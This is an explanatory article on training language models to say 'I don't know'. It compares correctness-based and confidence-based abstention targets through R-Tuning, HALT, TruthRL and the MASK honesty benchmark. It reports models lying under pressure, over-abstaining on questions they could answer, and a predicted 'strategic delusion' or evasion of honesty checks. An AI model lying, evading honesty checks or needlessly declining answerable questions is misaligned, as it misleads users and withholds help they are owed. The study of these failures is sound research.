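# Honesty or accuracy: when should a language model be trained to say "I don't know"?

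## Training a model to say "I don't know", and two ways to choose when

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Some of its answers to factual questions are fluent and specific but false, and researchers call these hallucinations. One remedy is abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

To train a model to abstain, a developer needs examples that pair some questions with an answer and others with "I don't know". The "I don't know" questions can be the ones the model gets wrong or the ones it is unsure of. The two choices overlap a good deal but are not the same, and researchers disagree about which one teaches a model to be honest.

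### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace such guesses to both stages of a model's training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to match the statistics of a huge body of text. It picks up spelling and grammar because their patterns recur everywhere, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a birthday appears in the text once or never, the model may learn that a date belongs in the sentence but very little about which date.

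This becomes a bound through a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any text generator can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid when the generator gives it a probability above some cut-off. The generator's error rate is then at least roughly twice its error rate as a sorter. Nobody can sort true birthdays from false ones without having seen them, so a generator will get them wrong too. In a stylised version of the problem, the hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text contains no errors and plenty of "I don't know". The bound depends on a weak form of calibration. Calibration means that confidence matches frequency, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Pretraining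 pushes models towards calibration, and later training can undo it.

Later training could also remove the guesses, and various methods do reduce them. But developers choose among models largely by their accuracy on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

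If each error loses *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. No threshold is right for every question. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift.

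Users also can't rely on an answer's wording to tell whether it is a guess. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The R-Tuning recipe

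OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the same research, says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Getting a model to abstain usually takes extra training. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) found that telling a model in the prompt that it may decline to answer was not enough, so they used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

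The standard recipe comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*. Their diagnosis is that ordinary fine-tuning makes guessing worse. It pairs every question with the correct answer, including questions about facts that the model never picked up in pretraining, and so the model learns to supply something that looks like an answer whatever it is asked. Their recipe changes the pairs:

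1. Take a set of training questions with known answers and put each question to the model once.
2. Compare each reply with the answer key. Questions the model got right go into one set, questions it got wrong into another.
3. For the first set, keep the correct answer as the text the model should learn to produce. For the second, replace it with an expression of ignorance such as "I don't know".
4. Fine-tune the model on both sets together, with the usual next-word objective, scoring only the reply and not the question.

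Step 2 gives each reply a correctness label, which comes from outside the model. The label here comes from an answer key, while other studies use a second model as judge.

These steps describe a variant that Zhang and colleagues call R-Tuning-R. Their main version keeps the correct answer for every question and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it, so that training uses every answer in the key. Later researchers who mention R-Tuning usually mean R-Tuning-R, which is relevant to abstention because it writes "I don't know" in place of the answer.

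Training a model to say "I don't know" does change how it answers. When asked what field Lee Alvin DuBridge works in, a conventionally fine-tuned model answered music, while the R-Tuning-R model answered that it did not know. The correct answer was physics. Both models correctly answered that Lion Air has its headquarters in Jakarta. On questions about invented things, such as the lifespan of a non-existent animal called the Leogoteo, the 13-billion-parameter R-Tuning-R model declined to answer 99.9% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the same model declined under 5% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it to.

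The results on ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, are more telling. After training, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 44% of the test questions from familiar subject areas and got 87% of those right. The conventionally fine-tuned model answered all of them and got 67% right. Before any fine-tuning, the model was right on 42% of the whole test and on 79% of the questions that the trained version later answered. The original model would therefore have been right on only about one in eight of the questions the trained version declined, so the model had learned to decline mostly questions it would have got wrong.

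A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers instead of declining. Over-abstention is declining questions it would have answered correctly. Yang and colleagues measure over-abstention as the share of questions the model used to get right that it now declines, which was about a sixth for the ParaRel model.

Accuracy on the answered questions doesn't measure this loss. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers all of 2,500 questions with 70% accuracy and another that answers only ten of them with 70% accuracy. Both get the same score, but the second is nearly useless. Something similar happened in the R-Tuning experiments. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, the smallest R-Tuning-R model answered under 6% of the familiar-subject questions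 and got 22% of those right, no better than guessing at random. It had not learned which questions to decline. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, cites two further groups who found that this kind of fine-tuning makes models decline too much.

### Splitting the questions by confidence

Only step 2 of the recipe needs the answer key to decide which questions the model should decline. Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant, R-Tuning-U, that makes this decision without the key. They put each question to the model ten times, with enough randomness in the sampling that the replies could differ, and measured how much they did differ by their entropy:

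*u* = − Σ *p*(*a*) ln *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the fraction of the ten replies that gave answer *a*, and the sum runs over the distinct answers. If all ten replies agree, *u* is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, *u* is about 0.69, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.30. The researchers then ranked the questions by *u* and marked the top half as uncertain.

As first built, the variant still took the correct answers from the answer key and appended "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to them. It also marked a fixed half of the training questions as unsure, so a model that knew nearly everything would still learn to express doubt about half of them. Tjandra and colleagues addressed both problems by setting an explicit entropy threshold. They trained the model to say "I don't know the answer" to questions above the threshold and to give its own original answer, right or wrong, to questions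 below it.

They also corrected the measure for differences in wording. Plain entropy counts "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as different answers, so a model that varies its phrasing looks unsure. Semantic entropy first groups the replies by meaning, using a second model to check whether two replies imply each other, and then calculates entropy over the groups.

Repeated sampling is only one way to estimate how sure a model is. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) took a single reply to each question and averaged the log-probabilities that the model assigned to the reply's tokens (words and word fragments). They ranked the questions by this average and trained the model to say "I'm not sure" for the lowest-ranked fraction. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier,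 called a probe, on the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally on the way to its output) to predict whether the model would answer correctly. All these methods estimate internal confidence, which is the probability of being right that can be read from the model's own token probabilities, repeated samples or activations. The probe is a mixed case, because it needs correctness labels for training but not for sorting new questions.

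There are mixed cases on the other side too. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and checked all ten against the key. They trained the model to decline when the share of right answers, which they call the expected accuracy, fell below a threshold. This still needs the key, but one lucky reply is no longer enough for a question to count as known. More recent work often drops the relabelled examples and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own replies and receives a reward for each. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, TruthRL, as giving +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. *TruthRL* (2025) sets the reward for abstaining at zero because a penalty led to more hallucination and a bonus led to too much abstention.

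### What it means for a model to believe its answer is wrong

The two ways of splitting the questions correspond to two training targets. A correctness target trains the model to decline the questions it answers wrongly, while a belief target trains it to decline when its internal confidence is below a threshold.

They also seem at first to match two virtues that people often treat as the same in everyday speech: honesty, which is asserting only what one believes, and truthfulness, which is asserting only what is true. Someone who believes and repeats a wrong date from a misprinted encyclopedia is being honest but not truthful. More formal definitions exist, but their details are disputed.

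In practice, saying that a model "believes its answer is wrong" means that its internal confidence in that answer is below the threshold. With a 50% threshold, this is close to the ordinary sense of "believes", since the model rates the answer as more likely wrong than right. With a 90% threshold, the phrase is looser, because a model with 70% confidence would decline to give an answer that it rates as probably correct. It would be more accurate to say that the model does not believe the answer firmly enough.

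There is some evidence that a model's internal confidence guides its behaviour, as belief does in people. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded their confidence in the options they chose. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was roughly ten times as large as that of the other explanations they tested. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the activations directly. The model abstained less when they pushed its activations towards the pattern typical of high confidence, and more when they pushed them the other way.

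However, the prompt in the second round urged caution. Even with that prompt, a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. They also found that the confidence a model states in words helped to predict abstention beyond what its token probabilities predicted, although stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. A single measure of internal confidence therefore captures only part of what the model uses to decide when to abstain. Two developers who both adopt a belief target but measure confidence differently will not get exactly the same list of questions to decline.

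### One hundred questions

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions, records whether the model's internal confidence in each answer meets the threshold, and then checks the answers against a key. The numbers here are invented.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is confident | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Model is unsure | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

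Under the belief target, the model should decline the 40 questions it is unsure of, and under the correctness target, the 38 it answers wrongly. Under both, it should answer the 50 questions on which it is confident and right, and decline the 28 on which it is unsure and wrong. The dispute over training targets is about the remaining 22, where the two differ. Ten of these are confident errors, which are wrong answers given with high internal confidence. The other twelve are lucky guesses, which are right answers given with low internal confidence. Some of these are not purely luck, because the model is right on 12 of the 40 questions it is unsure of, and 30% is far better than random guessing would do on birthdays.

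A model that followed the belief target perfectly would have 60% coverage, get 50 of its 60 answers right (83%), and over-abstain on 12 of the 62 questions it could have got right. A model that followed the correctness target perfectly would have 62% coverage, with no errors and no over-abstention. But these figures are for the training questions, which have an answer key. On a new question, the model has to decide whether to answer using only its own internal state, and the measure of confidence used here doesn't distinguish the 10 confident errors from the 50 confident right answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether correctness labels can still teach a model to tell them apart.

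Another difference is that the threshold affects only the belief target. If the developer raises it because errors have become more harmful, some of the 60 confident answers move into the unsure row, and the model is trained to decline those questions too. Under the correctness target, it is still trained to decline the same 38.

For each of the 22, the developer has to choose a response to train on. If the case is a confident error, such as a wrong birthplace that the model gives in all ten samples, the correctness target trains the model to say "I don't know" even though its internal confidence is high. The belief target, in the form that Tjandra and colleagues use, trains it to repeat the wrong birthplace. If the case is a lucky guess, such as a correct birthplace that appears in three of ten samples, the correctness target trains the model to state that birthplace outright, though most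 of its samples give other answers. The belief target trains it to withhold the correct answer.

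## The case for declining when the model believes it is wrong

A model is honest but mistaken when it names the wrong birthplace and is sure that the answer is right. Better information would correct that mistake, but it would not help a model that has the right town and names another, because that fault is dishonesty. A developer who calls both faults dishonesty loses track of which one the training is meant to fix.

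*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from inaccuracy, following a standard philosophical definition of lying. A model lies when it states something other than what it believes, intending someone to accept the statement as true. It is inaccurate when its belief is false. Either can occur without the other. Ren and colleagues worry that developers who confuse the two will present a gain in knowledge as a gain in honesty. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, fell as models grew and then rose as they grew further, but both changes may have had nothing to do with honesty.

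A guess is not a lie by this definition, because the model has no belief for the guess to contradict. A stricter standard of honesty is to assert only what one believes. A model that flatly states a made-up birthday violates this standard because it presents the date as something it believes. It could meet the standard by hedging or by saying "I don't know", so how we define honesty affects when we think a model should abstain.

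There is also an argument from what training can achieve. Take the hundred invented questions from the previous section, and suppose that the model can tell its 60 confident answers from its 40 unsure ones but can't tell right from wrong within either group. Under the correctness target, the usual next-word objective then pushes the model to match the frequencies in its training examples. It learns to decline a confident question 10 times in 60, the share it got wrong, and to answer an unsure one 12 times in 40, the share it got right. On a new batch with the same mix, it would answer 62 questions, but the number of right answers would be about

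50 × 5/6 + 12 × 3/10 ≈ 45

which is 73% of those it answers, against 83% for a model that followed the belief target. If the developer always takes the model's likeliest response instead of sampling, the gap closes, because the first model then also answers all 60 confident questions and declines all 40 unsure ones. On this supposition, correctness labels add either noise or nothing. The model could memorise which training questions it got wrong, but that wouldn't help with new ones. The supposition may of course be false.

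In the form that Tjandra and colleagues use, the belief target also needs only the model and a list of questions, so a developer can apply it where nobody has written an answer key or where checking answers would take an expert hours. How well the training works has to be tested separately. It does nothing about confident errors, which the developer has to tackle by other means, such as better training data or a search tool.

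### Telling a lie from a mistake

An answer key can't separate lies from mistakes, since it marks both as wrong. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) to separate them. They prompt a model about the same fact twice, once under pressure to misstate it and once without.

Each example centres on a proposition with one open slot, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was or was not above 5%. A human-written pressure prompt sets up a realistic task, such as writing a press statement, in which a false claim would serve some other goal. The writers avoided obvious fiction and phrases like "new evidence suggests", which might change the model's belief instead of testing whether it sticks to that belief.

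The researchers use neutral prompts to elicit the model's beliefs. They ask the direct question three times and, for yes/no propositions, add two related questions whose answers should be consistent with the first. A second model identifies the value each reply gives the proposition, and a program compares the values. If the replies vary or conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief. A statement under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief and as honest if it matches. Evasive replies and cases without a belief count as neither. The researchers measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, regardless of what the model said under pressure.

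The dataset has 1,500 examples, 500 of which the researchers keep private so that they can detect models that have overfitted to the public ones. The examples cover six situations:

- reporting widely known facts
- reporting facts that the model's instructions supply in private
- standing by a falsehood from earlier in the conversation
- supplying invented statistics
- continuing a draft that already contains falsehoods
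- writing disinformation on request

For the privately supplied facts, the researchers skip the belief prompts, because the model has the facts in front of it.

Most of the models that Ren and colleagues tested lied in more than a third of cases. A selection of their results, in percent:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
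| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5 | 21.5 | 51.0 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered honestly more often than any other model, but still less than half the time. When the researchers ran each pressure prompt ten times, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42% of the examples and GPT-4o on 63%. GPT-4o had accurate beliefs more than twice as often as Llama 2 7B, but it also lied about twice as often.

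Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. But the honesty score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, which raises the scores of small models because they often have no stable belief to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B lied in only 13% of cases, but it lied about half the time when it held a belief and took a clear position. When Ren and colleagues dropped the cases without a belief, the correlation between compute and honesty weakened but stayed negative, and it disappeared on the ten-run version of the score. The data better support the claim that scale increases knowledge without increasing honesty than the claim that scale makes models lie.

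Ren and colleagues checked in two ways whether these replies were really lies. They labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them. They also followed up GPT-4o's replies with a question meant to take it out of its role and remove the pressure. Its own report of whether it had lied matched their label in 83.6% of the clear cases. The weak point is intent, which they build into the scenarios and don't check case by case. According to Scale Labs' *MASK*, a web page with a leaderboard for the benchmark, about half the disinformation prompts are direct requests for the false position. It is debatable whether a model that writes a falsehood on request is lying to the person who requested it. The writers also worked adversarially against a set of existing models, according to the page, so the figures are weak evidence of how often models lie in ordinary use.

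Later models do much better. On the 500 private examples, the best scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard are about 96. Claude Sonnet 4 in "thinking" mode scores 95, and GPT-4o scores 60. These scores are again the percentage of cases without a lie, so they include cases where the model evades the question or has no belief about it. Scale Labs puts those at roughly 25–35% of cases across models. If that range holds for the top models, a score of 95 means an openly honest answer in perhaps two cases out of three.

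Two experiments with older models support the belief target better. Ren and colleagues instructed two Llama 2 models in their prompts to be honest, which raised the honesty score by 12.2% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger. Training the models' internal activations towards a pattern associated with honest prompts raised it by 6.6% and 13.1% respectively. Neither method gave the models new facts, so honesty can improve without the model knowing more.

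However, MASK doesn't measure whether a model admits to guessing, which matters most for abstention. If a model has no consistent belief about someone's birthday but gives a date anyway, MASK doesn't count the answer as a lie, even if the model states it firmly. The benchmark does show that researchers can measure belief separately from accuracy, which the belief target requires.

### How developers define honesty

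Developers haven't always distinguished honesty from accuracy. Ren and colleagues point out that in 2023 Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information", which this report calls truthfulness.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, separated honesty from accuracy. Its rule against lying concerned what the model believed. It prohibited "intentionally untrue statements" and the deliberate withholding of information that would change the user's understanding, and it asked the model to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence. A different chapter, on doing good work, required factual claims to be correct. Even there, the practical instruction depended on confidence, and a model without enough of it was supposed to look the answer up, hedge,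 or explain that it couldn't answer confidently.

The suggested phrases also depended on the model's confidence. A model should use words like "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" when it has one that could easily be wrong. One example was MD5 hashes, which are strings of characters that a standard procedure computes from any text. The model may recite the hash of "hello", which appears all over the web, but for "gremlin" it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool.

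The chapter on honesty also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This ranking resembles the correctness target because it is based on whether the answer is true, so even a lucky guess ranks above no answer. But a model can't know in advance which outcome it will get, so it has to choose by its confidence. The ranking also doesn't measure how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so it doesn't settle how confident the model should be before it answers.

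OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announces a version arranged around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises that value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. On that summary, the model must tell the user the truth about its own state, so a model that sincerely reports a firm but false belief has not obviously broken the rule. The rule also does not require calibration, since a model might sincerely report 90% confidence and be right half the time.

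Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models don't yet fully reflect the aim the document describes.

### Measuring what a model believes

MASK compares what a model says in one setting with what it says in another, but a belief target needs a number to compare with the threshold. There are several ways to get that number, and they can give different numbers for the same answer. Suppose a developer asks a model where a minor poet was born, and it replies "She was born in Lyon". The figures for this example are invented.

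| Measure | How the developer obtains it | Result | With a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the reply | 0.42 | Decline |
| Agreement among samples | Count how many of ten replies name Lyon | 0.90 | Answer |
| The model's own estimate | Ask whether Lyon is correct and read off the probability of "yes" | 0.60 | Answer |
| Probe on activations | Apply a classifier trained on other questions | 0.35 | Decline |

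The token probability is low partly because the model could have worded the same answer differently, and some of the probability goes to alternatives such as "Lyon" and "Lyon, France". Averaging over the tokens, as Asaria and colleagues do, reduces this effect. For a five-token reply, the average (a geometric mean) is the fifth root of 0.42, about 0.84. That figure can rank questions, but it isn't the probability that the poet was born in Lyon.

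Counting samples avoids the wording problem, but an answer that appears in nine replies out of ten can still be a misconception the model has absorbed from many web pages. Asking the model for its own estimate means posing a new question about whether Lyon is correct, and the model may respond to the suggestion of Lyon as well as to what it has stored about the poet.

The probe is the hardest to interpret. Its designer trained it on correctness labels, so it estimates whether the answer is right, not whether the model believes it. A low reading might mean that the model doubts its answer. It might also mean that the probe is detecting a pattern in the activations that tends to accompany errors but plays no part in how the model answers. In that case, the reading gives the developer a reason to doubt the answer but doesn't show that the model doubts it.

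Someone who defends the belief target on grounds of honesty therefore has reason to prefer measures of what the model itself would say over a probe, even if the probe predicts errors better. MASK's extra questions offer a further check. If the model answers Lyon when asked where a poet was born, but the Seine when asked which river runs through her home town, it has no settled belief about her birthplace. A cautious developer could require several measures to agree and train the model to decline when they conflict, though it would then answer fewer questions. Even with these checks, belief is harder to verify than an answer is to check against a key, and critics hold this against the whole approach. A measure that works before training may also shift once the developer trains on it.

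### Whether there is a belief to be honest about

If language models have no beliefs, they can be neither honest nor dishonest, and the argument so far doesn't apply to them. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) take this objection seriously. They reject as too simple the argument that models must have beliefs because they know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something means believing it. People can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow knows nothing about wildlife. A model's internal states might likewise carry information without the model knowing anything.

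Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that these states represent the world, and don't merely help to predict text as some worry, but argue that even a detailed internal model of the world would not consist of beliefs. On a widely held view, a state is a belief because truth is its standard of correctness. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, I haven't made a mistake just because I'm not, but I have if I believe it. Pretraining holds a model's states to another standard, which is how well they help to predict the next token in the training text. A false but simpler picture of the world would meet that standard perfectly if it predicted the text well.

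Hofweber and colleagues reply that few people use a model that has only been pretrained. Developers then train models with human ratings, and raters can reward truthful answers. This training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth, so truth can become part of the standard those states have to meet, and they can become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence, such as not holding contradictory beliefs, apply to some language models and not to others. They also propose an account of credence, or strength of belief, based only on next-token probabilities.

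The reply is incomplete, since raters can only reward what they take to be true, and they also reward answers for being helpful or concise. It also implies that, if training for truth is what gives a model beliefs, the belief target depends on earlier outside judgements of what is true. Fine-tuning a model to repeat its own confident answers, right or wrong, does nothing to keep its internal states accurate. A defender of the belief target can accept this and say that outside judgements belong in the earlier training, which builds the beliefs, while abstention training teaches the model to speak in line with them.

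Ren and colleagues take a more practical approach, leaving open whether models believe things as people do. They define a model's belief as an answer that it gives when nothing pushes it to lie and that is consistent with its answers to related questions. For example, a model that believes in this sense that Paris is the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the French capital. Larger models pass these consistency checks more often, which is some evidence that the checks measure something real. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that consistency shows only that a model represents the world, and that an imagined world can be consistent too.

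Whether language models have beliefs may matter less for abstention training than the word "honesty" suggests. A developer can measure whether a model's answers are stable and train it to decline when they aren't, without settling that question. But if models have no beliefs, the developer could not defend a confident error as an honest mistake and would have to justify the training target by its results alone.

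## The case for declining when the model is in fact wrong

A user who copies a wrong birthplace into a family tree ends up with the same mistake whether the model believed the answer or made it up. The case for the correctness target is therefore that a model should decline to give an answer that would mislead someone, however confident the model is.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues in detail for judging AI statements by their truth. It covers the standards that regulators, certifiers and industry bodies might set for AI speech, not how to train a model to abstain. But it suggests that developers could train on the evaluations certifiers would use, so part of the argument carries over to training.

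### Truthful, honest and undeluded

Evans and colleagues define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement *S*:

- A system is truthful if it states only what is true: states(*S*) ⇒ true(*S*).
- A system is undeluded if it believes only what is true: believes(*S*) ⇒ true(*S*).
- A system is honest if it states only what it believes: states(*S*) ⇒ believes(*S*).

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. A model that makes a confident error is honest but deluded, while one that states a lucky guess as fact is truthful on that occasion but not honest. Evans and colleagues still think a fully truthful system would almost certainly be honest, presumably because no system could keep getting things right by luck.

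They also point out that a system that has no beliefs and never states anything has all three properties. A developer who only penalises falsehoods could end up with a system close to this, so the training has to reward useful answers too.

Under the MASK benchmark's definition, a model lies only if it contradicts what it believes. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie without reference to belief. They count a falsehood as a lie if it was strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. For example, a sales assistant trained to maximise purchases might learn to make a false claim about a product because the claim increases sales. The claim costs buyers the same amount whether or not the assistant believes it.

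### Why honesty may not be enough

An outsider can check whether a product does what a sales assistant claims without knowing how the assistant works. Checking whether the assistant believes the claim is much harder. Evans and colleagues point out that a developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected could build one that is hard to interpret, or one to which the idea of belief barely applies. Training could unintentionally have the same effect if systems that evade the honesty check earn more reward. MASK has since shown that researchers can measure some beliefs by asking neutral questions, but it tested models that had not been trained to defeat that method.

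Another difficulty with an honesty standard is assigning responsibility. If a company's spokesperson sincerely tells the public something her colleagues know to be false, the company has misled people even though she was honest. An AI product made of many connected parts could mislead people in the same way, without any part being dishonest. Under a truthfulness standard, the company would be responsible if the system as a whole could have avoided the falsehood. This matters more for regulation than for abstention training, where a developer usually works on one model.

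The third problem is what Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. Suppose a developer rewards the sales assistant for saying that a supplement cures colds and penalises it for saying anything it doesn't believe. Training can satisfy both demands by making the assistant believe the supplement works. This could happen by accident, or a developer could deliberately choose delusions that mislead users but cause the system little trouble. A system might even change its own beliefs for as long as it needed to state the falsehood.

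Strategic delusion is a prediction, and at least one finding points the other way, since a model trained into bluffing still represented the truth. The prediction also applies only weakly to the belief target as Tjandra and colleagues use it. They measure confidence before training and then keep the labels fixed, so nothing rewards the model for becoming more confident. The risk would be greater if a developer kept measuring confidence during training and rewarded confident answers without checking whether they were correct.

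Evans and colleagues still think honesty certification could be one part of a truthfulness standard. In *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research, Evans asks for techniques that improve both honesty and truthfulness.

### Negligent falsehoods

No system can avoid every falsehood, and often nobody knows for certain which statements are false. Evans and colleagues therefore propose the weaker standard of avoiding negligent falsehoods. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The acceptable likelihood depends on the context and the wording. A claim that is more than 50% likely to be true can still fail if the system states it with much more confidence than is warranted. An unsure system can always decline to answer or say how uncertain it is.

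Assessors would decide what was feasible by looking at the information the system had or could easily have found, and at what AI systems of the time could understand. They would ignore why the system made the statement. They would also ignore how capable the system was, because otherwise a company could escape blame by deploying a weak one. They could compare it with other systems built for similar purposes. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim is negligent if almost all comparable systems would have said something much closer to the truth, including "I don't know".

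This standard takes the available evidence into account, but not the individual model's belief. Suppose a model is certain of a wrong birthplace because every available source repeats the same misprint. Other systems would make the same mistake, so the answer isn't negligent. If most comparable systems would have named the right town or declined, the answer is negligent, however certain the model was. The correctness target would train the model to decline in both cases, and the belief target in neither. A lucky guess would meet the standard, because the assessors judge truth by everything known at the time of the assessment. The standard is therefore closer to the correctness target, but it excuses errors that no comparable system could have caught.

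"I don't know" is a statement about the model itself, so its truth depends on what the model believes. Evans and colleagues accept that, without reliable tools for looking inside a system, assessors would have only indirect evidence of whether such a statement is true, which would often not be enough.

*Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* proposes applying the standard to model development. It aims for language models that are competitive with the best of their time and rarely state negligent falsehoods in deployment. To turn the standard into training labels, a developer would need to know both what is true and what other models would have said. The two methods below need only a reference answer and a judge.

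### HALT: keeping the parts the model gets right

R-Tuning-R replaces a whole answer with "I don't know", which wastes a lot when only the last step of a long answer is wrong. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, apply correctness labels to parts of answers instead. They build each training example as follows:

1. Show the pretrained model four worked examples and have it write its own response to a question.
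2. Split the response into fragments, such as single facts in a biography or single steps in a calculation.
3. Give a larger model, Llama 3 405B, the reference solution or the relevant Wikipedia article, and have it find the incorrect fragments.
4. In a biography, delete the incorrect facts. In mathematics, medicine and coding, where later fragments may depend on earlier ones, cut everything from the first error onwards and write "Unsure from here".

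They then fine-tune the model on the edited responses. To control how cautious it becomes, they sample five responses to each question and choose one of higher or lower accuracy to edit. For the fifth-century saint Daniel the Stylite, the most cautious setting trains the model to give only the date of his death, while the least cautious trains it to give four facts.

The researchers used HALT to train one Llama 3 70B model on all four subjects at the most cautious setting. On average, 87% of the model's fragments were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its completeness, the number of correct fragments divided by the number a full answer needs, was 25%, about half the figure for ordinary fine-tuning. Taking these averages at face value, for every 100 fragments that full answers would need, ordinary fine-tuning produces about 47 correct fragments and 45 wrong ones, while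 HALT produces about 25 correct and 4 wrong. HALT therefore produces about 41 fewer wrong fragments, but also about 22 fewer correct ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful the errors are. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the same model on each subject separately. With correctness and completeness weighted equally, HALT scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on biographies (0.33 against 0.26, where 1 is perfect), about the same on mathematics and medicine, and slightly lower on coding. The gain on biographies did not come just from shorter answers, since training on responses cut at random to the same average length scored only 0.12.

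*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* has elements of both sides of the dispute. Its stated aim is a model that produces only what it is confident about, but its labels record whether each fragment is correct. The paper never compares those labels with the model's internal confidence. It relies on earlier findings that language models are fairly well calibrated, in which case the two would mostly agree. HALT would still delete a confident error in a biography, as the correctness target requires.

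### TruthRL: rewarding right answers and abstentions

*TruthRL* uses reinforcement learning with the reward described earlier (+1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error). The model produces a group of replies to each question, and training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose two of eight replies are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is (2 − 4)/8 = −0.25, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. With four right and two wrong, the average is +0.25 and the abstentions become less likely. Training therefore favors abstention when fewer than half of the attempted answers are right, which is the threshold that a one-point penalty implies. If abstentions also scored −1, the model would gain nothing by abstaining instead of answering wrongly.

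The researchers trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that come with web pages to consult, and had a larger model compare the answers with the key. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions, in percent:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
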